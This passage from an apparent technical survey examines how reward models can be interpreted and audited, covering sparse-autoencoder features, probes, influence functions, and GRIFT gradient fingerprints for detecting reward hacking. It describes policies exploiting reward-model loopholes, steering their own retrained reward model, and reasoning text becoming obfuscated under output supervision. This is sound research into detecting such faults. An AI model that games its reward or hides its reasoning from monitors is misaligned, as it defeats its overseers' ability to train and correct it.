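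In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether the method was better than reading high-scoring examples and testing hunches by editing them. The reply was that an edit often changes several things at once. For example, shortening an answer may also remove its final full stop, which the model rewards, and the features would reveal that side effect. The study does not compare the two approaches directly. The reward model it used was also old and weak, so current ones may not share its crude preferences.

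#### SARM: computing the score from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed the error term by building the autoencoder into the reward model. Their model, SARM, works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using the last token of each text sequence.
2. Discard all the layers above the middle one.
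3. Attach a head that computes the score as a weighted sum of feature activities.
4. Freeze the autoencoder's encoder and train the head and the lower layers on preference pairs.

The dictionary for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for one response. The score is exactly $\sum_i z_i w_i$, where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its learned weight.

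The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.8. The largest version's score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised encoder of the same size replaced the pretrained one. Pretraining the encoder therefore makes the reward model more accurate, but that isn't evidence that the features have clear meanings.

The feature descriptions are less convincing. GPT-4o wrote them from texts that activated each feature. One positively weighted feature is labelled "ethical considerations", but one of its three published examples is a stock closing line inviting further questions. Another feature, negatively weighted, is labelled "derogatory and offensive", but its examples include a mild joke about sausages and advice on living under an alias. A person might have described either feature quite differently.

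Training could also change what the features represent. The encoder is frozen, but the layers below it continue to change, so it may receive internal states unlike those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues wrote the feature descriptions after this training, which keeps them from being out of date but doesn't ensure that each feature still represents one thing.

They also tested whether a feature could control the model's preferences. They chose the feature most strongly associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. They published only two plots as evidence and gave no effect sizes.

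Part of that result was certain in advance, because the score is linear in the weight and changing the weight must change the score of every response in which the feature is active. The informative part is that few other scores changed, even among rejected responses to safety prompts. This suggests that the feature is mostly active in safe answers, at least when the prompt concerns safety.

#### SAFER: finding safety features

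Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in ordinary reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a layer three quarters of the way through each model. For every feature they added up its activity over all preferred responses, $h^+$, and over all rejected ones, $h^-$, and computed

$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

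The constant $C$, the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features, prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative values for their relevance to safety, from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept the 32 features that scored 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2 points.

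To test the 32 features, the researchers used them to give each preference pair a safety score. They then reversed the human labels on the highest-scoring pairs and trained a new reward model. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench after they reversed 5% of the labels.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.30% | 89.39% |
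| At random | 92.84% | 84.08% |
| By the reward model's own score gap | 77.70% | 57.54% |
| By the 32 features | 71.76% | 91.34% |

Choosing pairs by their features made safety judgements worse but left chat judgements intact. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy from 92.30% to 94.20% in the smaller model and from 94.86% to 96.46% in the larger one.

This shows that the features can be used to find preference pairs about safety. It doesn't show how much each feature contributes to the score, because Shi and colleagues edited the data rather than the features. A text classifier trained to recognise safety topics might select similar pairs, but they did not compare their method with one.

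Their leading example also shows how a plausible label can mislead. Feature 1472 has the largest contrast, 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active in the preferred responses as in the rejected ones. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. A reward model trained for safety should penalise such content, yet the feature is more active in the preferred responses. It may respond to the topic of harm, including in refusals that explain why a request is harmful. An auditor who relied on the label would conclude that the reward model encourages abuse.

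### Concept directions and probes

Researchers can also begin with a concept and look for a matching direction in the internal state. They collect pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as agreeing or disagreeing with the user, and take the average difference between the internal states. The cosine between this *concept direction* and the reward direction is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To check for a causal effect, researchers add multiples of the concept direction to the internal state and record how the score changes.

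Nadaf did this for six concepts. The last column of the table divides the slope by the alignment and is not in the published Skywork results.

| Concept | Alignment | Score change per unit added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
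| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both raise Skywork's score by similar amounts. The six directions probably share a common component, perhaps one for well-written answers in general, that accounts for much of the effect. These numbers therefore may not mean that Skywork rewards agreement and wordiness more than helpfulness.

The causal check adds little here. All six ratios lie between 2.8 and 3.0, so the slopes are almost entirely predictable from the alignments. This is expected, because adding a small vector near a linear head changes the score by the vector's dot product with the reward direction. The check confirms that the head is linear, but not that the "agreement" direction represents agreement.

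Tests on actual text gave the opposite result. Nadaf compared Skywork's scores for responses with and without particular biases, and the model scored the sycophantic and longer versions lower, with standardised effects of −5.82 for sycophancy and −1.13 for length. These figures are very uncertain because they come from only two and three pairs of texts, respectively. Also, agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. Still, because the two results conflict, neither is a safe basis for saying what Skywork rewards.

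In ArmoRM, all the alignments were small (at most 0.080), and the verbosity direction slightly lowered the score. This is consistent with ArmoRM's explicit correction for verbosity, although Nadaf's figures are only for the average of the 19 heads.

The directions for different qualities also overlap. Nadaf computed one direction each for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosines between pairs of these directions ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM. So moving Skywork's internal state one unit along any of these directions also moves it more than half a unit along each of the others.

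*Probes* are small classifiers trained to predict a quality from a reward model's internal state. MRMBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares reward models by how well probes can predict six dimensions of preference. This helps to identify models that fail to represent a dimension at all.

But a probe can succeed on information that has no effect on the score. Suppose the first number in an internal state records whether a response is polite, and the reward direction has a zero in that position. A probe for politeness would be perfectly accurate, but politeness would add nothing to the score and put no pressure on the policy. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the information is available for the reward model to use. To find out whether the model rewards it, a researcher has to measure the probe direction's effect on the score.

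### Describing behaviour instead of parts

Some methods describe which texts score highly without examining the model's internal parts. For example, Christian and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer, so their scan can't miss a one-token answer with an unexpectedly high score. They found that reward models tend to overvalue common words and rank answers differently depending on how the question is worded. Word frequency is a plausible hidden influence on other scores too, and few people would have thought to create a labelled head for it.

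A list of the tokens a reward model scores highest and lowest doesn't show why they got those scores. If "love" scores highly, the cause may be its meaning, its frequency or its fit with the question. Scoring single tokens also can't reveal preferences that take more than one token to express, such as favouring careful reasoning or agreement with a user's mistake.

*SEAL* (2024) uses a language model to label full responses in a preference dataset for features that developers want to reward and features they don't. It then fits a regression that predicts the reward model's scores from these labels. The coefficient for each feature is its *feature imprint*, an estimate of how many points the feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

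Imprints have readable names from the start, but their values depend on which features are in the regression. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for thoroughness and nothing for length. Half the responses are thorough, and 80% of those are long, compared with 20% of the rest. Long responses average 1.6 points and short ones 0.4, so a regression on length alone would give length an imprint of 1.2. Adding thoroughness to the regression would correct the imprints to 2 for thoroughness and 0 for length. If every thorough response were long and every other response short, no regression could separate the two properties, as in the earlier example.

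A researcher can reduce this problem by rewriting responses to change one feature at a time. But an imprint describes the reward model's outputs, so even very good evidence wouldn't identify a component that someone could edit.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

Developers often want one reward model to reward both helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. If separate parts of the network handled these two qualities, a researcher could measure the pressure from each. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested whether the parts are separate by training 54 small reward models. They used six versions of the language models GPT-2 and SmolLM2. For each version, they trained one model on helpfulness comparisons, one on harmlessness comparisons and one on both, and repeated this with three random seeds.

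The mixed models were often worse than the specialised ones. On pairs where the right response was to refuse a dangerous request, the harmlessness models averaged 96% accuracy and the mixed models 42%. Overall, of the items that at least one specialised model got right, the mixed models got 62% of the harmlessness items and 57% of the helpfulness items right.

To find the neurons behind each quality, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the most active 10% in each specialised model. The neurons selected for helpfulness and for harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. They then switched off groups of these neurons in the mixed models:

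| Neurons switched off | Change on harmlessness tasks | Change on helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for both | −10.00 points | −4.40 points |
| Selected for harmlessness only | −1.18 points | −0.76 points |
| Selected for helpfulness only | 0.00 points | −0.83 points |

The shared neurons clearly matter most. With a 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, too small a difference to explain the gap. However, the method selects neurons for high activity, not for a difference in activity between good and bad responses. Neurons that are very active on all text would appear in both sets, and switching them off would harm almost any task. The high random overlap suggests something similar, because two random tenths would overlap by only about 5% if the selected neurons were spread evenly over the layers. The selected neurons must therefore be concentrated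 in certain layers.

To test whether the shared neurons contain a conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova copied their activity from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored the outcome as 1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.500, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.039 and 0.088, which barely differ, so the evidence for a conflict is limited to harmlessness tasks.

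Some opposition was likely on those tasks because the specialised models gave opposite answers. The helpfulness models were right on only 0.2% of the dangerous requests mentioned above. Copying activity from two models that disagree so strongly should pull the mixed model in different directions, whichever neurons determine the answer. The experiment is useful because it shows that the shared neurons do determine it, while the neurons selected for only one quality showed no such opposition.

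Tanwar and Atanasova also conclude that the neurons for one quality often suppress the other. When they switched off the selected neurons in the harmlessness models, accuracy rose from 6% to 33% on pairs that called for an answer, but fell from 99% to 71% on comparable pairs that called for a refusal. Both accuracies moved towards 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the scores of preferred and rejected responses moved closer to zero. Damage that makes the scores less informative would produce the same pattern, even if the neurons for one quality didn't suppress the other.

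In these small models, helpfulness and harmlessness mostly depend on the same neurons. A larger network may separate them better, and a sparse autoencoder might find distinct features within the shared neurons. Until someone shows such a separation, a researcher who finds strong pressure from these neurons can't attribute it to either quality.

### When a part deserves its label

Three conditions together justify calling part of a reward model "the length part" or "the safety part".

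A person or language model should be able to use a part's label to predict which unseen responses activate that part. The test needs difficult cases that distinguish the proposed meaning from similar ones. For Feature 1472, these would include responses that promote harm, responses that refuse to cause it and neutral discussions of the subject. Examples used to write the label can't count as evidence for it.

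**Editing the part should change how much the model rewards the named quality.** To test this, researchers can measure the average score gap between pairs of responses that differ only in that quality, before and after the edit. If the part really represents length, weakening it should shrink the gap between long and short versions of the same answer. A change in scores alone isn't enough, because editing any part that affects the score will cause one.

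**The rewards for other qualities stay the same.** The researcher repeats the measurement with pairs that differ in accuracy, tone or safety. If weakening the length part reduces the length gap from 1.0 to 0.2 and the accuracy gap from 2.0 to 1.9, the label is reasonable. If the accuracy gap instead falls to 0.4, both gaps have shrunk by 80% and the edit has just weakened the whole reward. The researcher also edits random parts, scaling the edits to have a similar effect on the total score, to see how much change to expect by chance.

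These tests should include responses from the policy being trained, because a part that looks specific on public preference pairs can respond to something else once the policy starts writing unusual text. It would also be sensible to require a direction to pass these tests before removing it to correct a bias, since editing a mislabelled part may remove something useful.

Parts that fail can still be measured as a group. In the example with thoroughness and length, different descriptions divide the score between the two differently, but the total is always the same, so their combined pressure is well defined even when their separate shares are not. A researcher can report the combined pressure from a set of overlapping features and describe the responses it favours without claiming to know which feature is responsible.

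## Tracing reward errors to preference data and policy samples

People can read a preference pair, so they don't need to test what it means as they would with a neuron or a feature. If a reward model overrates long answers, the cause may be a few hundred comparisons in which annotators picked the longer answer for no good reason. Each comparison contributed gradients to the reward model's training, and those gradients can help a researcher find the ones responsible. The same approach works for the responses that a policy writes during reinforcement learning, although these change as the policy learns.

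### How strongly one pair changes the reward model

Let $h_p$ and $h_r$ be the reward model's final internal states for the preferred and the rejected response. The score is $w \cdot h + b$, so the Bradley-Terry gradient for the reward direction $w$ and its size are

$$\nabla_w L = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)(h_p - h_r), \qquad \|\nabla_w L\| = \big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\|h_p - h_r\|$$

where $\Delta$ is the score gap. The first factor is the prediction error. The second is the distance between the two internal states, which has nothing to do with whether the model ranks the pair correctly.

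Suppose a reward model ranks two pairs wrongly, each by a margin of 2, so both have an error factor of 0.88. One pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer. The model's internal states for these two responses are 10 units apart, so the gradient has size 8.8. The other pair contrasts correct code with code that has one bug. Its states are 1 unit apart, so its gradient has size 0.88. If the model instead ranked the refusal pair correctly by a margin of 2, that pair's gradient would be 1.2, which would still change the reward direction more than the code pair does.

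Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Distance Distracts* that reward model training underweights pairs with small but decisive differences and overweights pairs with many superficial differences, because a pair's gradient grows with the distance between the two responses' representations. In RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

The formula is exact only for the reward direction. For the layers below, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound, assuming that a small change in the weights moves two nearby internal states in nearly the same way. The bound implies that close pairs have small gradients, but it doesn't guarantee large gradients for distant ones. In their measurements, however, the gradient of the whole network did increase with distance among pairs with similar score gaps.

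Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\frac{\mu}{\|h_p - h_r\| + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the average distance is 5, the two wrongly ranked pairs in the example get weights of 0.5 and 5, and both gradients on the reward direction become 4.4.

The researchers trained reward models from two small language models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The table shows how many percentage points NormBT added to each model's accuracy on RewardBench.

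| Model and dataset | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | +0.56 | −0.55 | 0.00 | +5.30 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | +1.40 | −0.11 | +2.50 | +5.23 |
| Gemma, Skywork | +2.52 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +3.25 |
| Llama, Skywork | −2.23 | +0.44 | −1.08 | +7.55 |

The gains are largest for reasoning, as the theory predicts, while other categories sometimes get worse. Without the running average, Gemma's average accuracy on the first dataset fell to 67.8%, below the 72.3% of ordinary training. Xie and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of up to about 400 responses to a prompt, as a stand-in for policy training. A larger reward model gave higher scores to the responses that the NormBT model picked.

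A small distance may also mean that the two responses are about equally good and that the annotator mostly guessed. NormBT gives such labels more weight too, so its benefit probably depends on careful labelling.

### Influence functions and TracIn

To tell whether a preference pair caused a particular error, a researcher needs to measure that error, for example as the reward model's loss on a *validation set* of trusted comparisons, and work out how training on the pair affects that measurement. The size of the pair's gradient doesn't show this by itself.

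An *influence function* estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Let $L(\phi)$ be the average training loss and $\ell_i(\phi)$ the loss on pair $i$. Giving pair $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves the minimum to a point where

$$\nabla L(\phi) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\phi) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_i = 0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in the weights and applying the chain rule to the validation loss $f$ gives

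$$I_i = \frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

A positive value means the pair raises the validation loss, so it is harmful as measured on that validation set. Removing one of $n$ pairs corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$ and should change the validation loss by about $-I_i/n$.

The Hessian of a large model is too big to compute or invert. TracIn avoids it by following the training steps. A step on pair $i$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla \ell_i$, which changes the validation loss $f$ by approximately $-\eta\,\nabla f \cdot \nabla \ell_i$. Adding these changes over every step that used the pair estimates its total effect. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the score with the opposite sign, so positive values mean a reduction in $f$.

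#### An example with 100 pairs

Suppose a reward model has two weights, one for thoroughness and one for length, and is trained on 100 pairs of responses. In 80 pairs, the responses differ only in thoroughness, and people preferred the more thorough one 60 times. In the other 20, they differ only in length, and people preferred the longer one 15 times. Both preference rates are 75%, so the model learns a weight of $\ln 3$, about 1.10, for each property.

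The validation set is a single pair in which an expert preferred a short, thorough answer to a long, careless one. The model scores both at 1.10, so its validation loss is 0.693. The table compares the two methods for one training pair of each kind, with a learning rate of 1 for TracIn.

| Training pair | Loss change from one step (TracIn) | Influence | Predicted loss change if removed | Actual loss change |
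|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough response preferred | −0.125 | −0.83 | +0.0083 | +0.0084 |
| Long response preferred | +0.125 | +3.33 | −0.0333 | −0.0339 |

Both methods identify the pair that favours length as harmful. TracIn gives the two pairs effects of equal size because it is computed from a single step. The influence function gives the length pair four times the effect of the other pair. Only 20 pairs determine the length weight, so each can move it further.

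Reversing the label of that length pair has a larger effect than removing it. The influence function predicts a change of −0.133, and retraining gives −0.118. The estimate becomes less accurate as the change to the data grows, even in a model this simple.

### Finding biased and mistaken feedback

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used the method to look for labels that favour length or sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons. For the length experiment, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. For the sycophancy experiment, they reversed 4.17% to favour the response that two language models had rated as more sycophantic.

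Min and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network and trains small added matrices. The gradient for one pair still had 42 million entries. They compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, which approximately preserved products between gradients, and replaced the inverse Hessian with an approximation called DataInf. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression.

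The validation set for length, Concise, held 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response, and the one for sycophancy held 171 pairs in which they had preferred the less sycophantic response. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reversed pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
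|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance to validation pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence functions also found more of the reversed pairs than GPT-4o did by judging which response was more helpful, at the same false positive rate. The difference was 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

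An auditor would still have to read many pairs whose labels were not reversed. A threshold that catches 80% of the reversed length labels also flags about a third of all other pairs. In a dataset of 15,000 pairs, the auditor would read roughly 5,500 to find about 790 reversed ones, or one in seven, compared with one in 15 when reading at random.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be real labelling mistakes in the original dataset. Min and colleagues tested this on that dataset without reversing any labels. People judged that 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence were mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

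#### The validation set determines which fault is found

An influence score measures harm only with respect to a particular validation set. If the expert in the 100-pair example had instead preferred a long, thorough answer to a short, careless one, the influence of the length pair would change from +3.33 to −0.67. The pair would then be helpful, even though the training data and the reward model were the same.

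In the experiments, the Concise set detected length bias better than either a set of pairs with longer preferred responses or the full validation data. Using a validation set from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUC to 0.620. As few as 50 well-chosen, trusted pairs were enough for good detection, but a researcher has to suspect a fault before choosing pairs that reveal it. A Concise set will also flag correct labels where the longer answer was better.

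### Responses in one round of policy training

In policy training, a response changes the policy's weights, and the updated policy then generates different responses, which change the weights further. Gradients can't capture this second effect because sampling text isn't differentiable. Influence functions also assume a fixed dataset, which policy training lacks.

Hu and colleagues therefore limit attribution to a single round, in which the policy generates a batch of responses and PPO trains on that batch. For language models, the quantity they trace is

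$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where the average runs over responses from the policy at the start of the round and $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage at the last token. A response's score is the product of the gradient of $f$ and the gradient of the PPO objective for that response. The score is roughly a measure of whether one response pushes the policy in the same direction as the batch as a whole. The researchers drop some or all of the responses with negative scores and train on the rest.

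The detoxification test used GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Each round, it continued 256 short prompts, and a toxicity classifier provided the reward. The evaluation used toxic texts from another dataset as prompts and scored the continuations with a different classifier, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely exploited the first one. Filtering removed about half of the responses. The policy trained on the rest overtook the ordinarily trained policy in less than half as many rounds, and total computing time fell to about a quarter.

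This filter finds responses that disagree with the batch, which are not necessarily responses that the reward model scores wrongly. In the earlier four-response example with separate rewards for correctness and length, the long wrong answer has a positive advantage because it is long. Its gradient agrees with the total, so the filter would keep it. To find reward errors, a researcher could compute $f$ with a trusted reward, in this case correctness alone, while leaving the policy's actual reward unchanged:

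| Response | Advantage under the actual reward | Product with total gradient | Product with correctness gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | −0.5 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| Long, correct | 1.5 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| Short, wrong | −1.5 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| Long, wrong | 0.5 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 |

The last column is negative only for the two responses that the length reward scores incorrectly. The trusted reward serves the same purpose here as the validation set does for preference data.

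### Gradient fingerprints of reward hacking

A researcher may have no trusted reward for the policy's responses. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look for *reward hacking*, where a policy earns reward through a loophole without doing the intended task, by grouping responses with similar gradients. Their method, GRIFT, has five steps:

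1. Choose the five layers where the policy's internal state changes most from one layer to the next, and add LoRA matrices to them.
2. For each response, compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to those matrices.
3. Compress the gradient with a random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the response's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. Inspect the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and label one cluster as hacking. Strong language models did this job in the experiments.

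The fingerprint contains no reward, so it shows which way a response would push the policy but not how hard.

The tests used rewards that a program can check. In the mathematics and coding tasks, the prompt contained a disguised hint that gave away the answer. A correct response counted as a hack if the policy failed once the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one. In a set of multiple-choice logic questions, a response counted as a hack if the chosen answer was right but GPT-5 judged the reasoning to be wrong.

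On the logic questions, GRIFT reached an F1 score of about 80%. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the method flags. A language model that read the policy's reasoning scored about 40%. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see whether the policy can already give the rewarded answer, scored about 60%. On code, the scores were about 80% for GRIFT, 10% for the language model and 60% for TRACE. GRIFT became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because its clustering tends to form groups of similar size.

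Wang and colleagues also used GRIFT to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant and sampled new responses. They then kept the responses with correct answers, removed suspected hacks and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. The table shows accuracy on the intended task.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
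| Stopped early, no fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned after TRACE filtering | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned after GRIFT filtering | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Trained without loopholes | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

The comparison with random selection shows that the fingerprints contain useful information. Clustering the policy's internal states instead of its gradients usually detected hacks less well. However, each task had one dominant loophole, which suits a method with two clusters. A learned reward model may have many small errors, and the fingerprints might then differ most by topic or format. GRIFT also doesn't identify what caused the hacking, since a person or language model supplies the label after reading examples.

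### Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs

When developers retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest responses, the policy's behaviour also affects the reward model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model depends on which policy wrote the responses if no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences exactly, for example because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

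Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what the full policy gradient looks like in this loop. Let $J(\theta, \phi)$ be the usual objective, the expected score minus the KL penalty, and let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model's weights after retraining on the outputs of policy $\theta$. The gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{usual policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J}_{\text{parameter steering}}$$

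PPO computes only the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The parameter-steering part measures how a change in the policy alters the retrained reward model, and how that in turn alters the policy's expected score. Gauthier and colleagues show that the full gradient equals an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \bar g \cdot \mathcal{I}(x,y), \qquad \mathcal{I}(x,y) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

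Here $\bar g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's weights, averaged over the policy's responses. The vector $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ is the influence of one response on those weights, and $\ell$ is that response's loss in the reward model's training. The effective reward is the current score plus how much including this response in the retraining data would raise the policy's average score.

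For example, a reward model might give every response the same score, $\phi$, which is its only parameter. Retraining minimises half the squared difference between $\phi$ and each response's true value $U$, so $\phi$ becomes the average value of the policy's responses. The usual gradient is zero because all the scores are equal. But the steering term is $-(\phi - U)$, so the effective reward is $\phi - (\phi - U) = U$. The full gradient moves the policy towards better responses because they will raise the score after retraining.

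The correction doesn't always point in a good direction. With this squared loss, the steering term is

$$-\,(r - U)\;\bar g^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r(x,y)$$

An overrated response loses reward if the product of the last three factors is positive, but gains reward if it is negative, because correcting the response's score would then raise the scores of the policy's other responses. A policy that follows the full gradient therefore has an incentive to influence its own reward model, which may not make the reward model more accurate.

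The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Neural reward models don't satisfy this assumption. The theory also assumes that retraining reaches the minimum between policy updates, that the policy and reward functions are smooth, that the space of prompts and responses is compact and that the policy gives every response a nonzero probability. Gauthier and colleagues develop the argument for ratings of single responses and then extend it to preference pairs.

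Gauthier and colleagues argue that training without the steering term can lead to *alignment collapse*, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors. In their tests with small networks, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values. To counter it, they add an approximate steering term to the policy's objective as a penalty, using a TracIn-style product in place of the inverse Hessian.

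In an RLHF experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, the remedy prevented collapse and produced better-aligned responses than standard iterative training. This supports the remedy for one small language model, but it is weaker evidence for the formula, because a penalty that limits changes to the reward model's weights might help even if it estimated the steering term poorly.

### Checking influence estimates by retraining

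Critics often object that influence functions can't be trusted in large neural networks. The derivation requires a unique minimum, but these networks have many, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. The Hessian may not be invertible, and approximating it adds error. The worst-case error of DataInf grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare it with an exact calculation for a large language model. Success at detecting reversed labels doesn't resolve the objection, because influence scores could be accurate enough to find those labels but still wrong about their effect on training.

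To test that effect directly, Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the pairs with the most harmful influence and retrained the reward model. The table gives the results for length. The Verbose set contains the validation pairs in which people preferred the longer response, and the last column combines both sets, weighted by size.

| Labels reversed using influence scores | Concise | Verbose | Combined |
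|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| 3.28% | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original dataset, no added bias | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Accuracy on Concise rose with every additional batch of reversed labels, so the influence scores correctly predicted the direction of the change for a group of pairs in an 8-billion-parameter network. Combined accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from guessing, both with the original labels and after the reversals, so the results don't show a better reward model. Reversing labels mainly shifted the model's preference from long answers to short ones. Reversing randomly chosen pairs in which the preferred response was longer might have done the same, but the published comparison doesn't include that control.

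Hu and colleagues did include a random control in their tests on games and simulated control tasks. They removed the responses or actions with negative scores from one round and retrained from the same starting weights. This usually improved performance, while removing a similar number at random usually reduced it. Most of those networks had only two layers of 64 units, so the detoxification run is more relevant to language models.

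The same experiments show where the estimates fail. In a driving simulation, filtering made the result worse in a round where ordinary PPO also made the policy worse. Removing every record with a negative score was often less effective than removing only some of them, probably because the effects of individual records don't simply add up. TracIn also assumes plain gradient descent, while the detoxification run used Adam. Hu and colleagues accept that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because the scores leave out how a response affects the data in later rounds.

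## Which tokens in a response receive the training signal

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but the size of a token's gradient also depends on how likely the policy was to choose it. That probability may have little to do with how much the token contributed to the score. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) reports that pressure on final answers can also change the reasoning text before them.

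### Equal advantages, unequal gradients

At each position, the policy computes one logit for each token in its vocabulary and applies a softmax to get probabilities. If it samples a token that had probability $p$, in a response with advantage $A$, the gradient is $A(1-p)$ on that token's logit and $-A\,p_v$ on the logit of every other token $v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of $v$. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba notes in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) that the absolute values of these gradients add up to $2|A|(1-p)$.

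With an advantage of 1, a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a gradient of 0.01 on its logit, and a token with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.8. But the policy samples likely tokens more often. Multiplying by $p$ gives the average size of this gradient over many samples:

| Probability $p$ | Gradient when sampled, $1-p$ | Average, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
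| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

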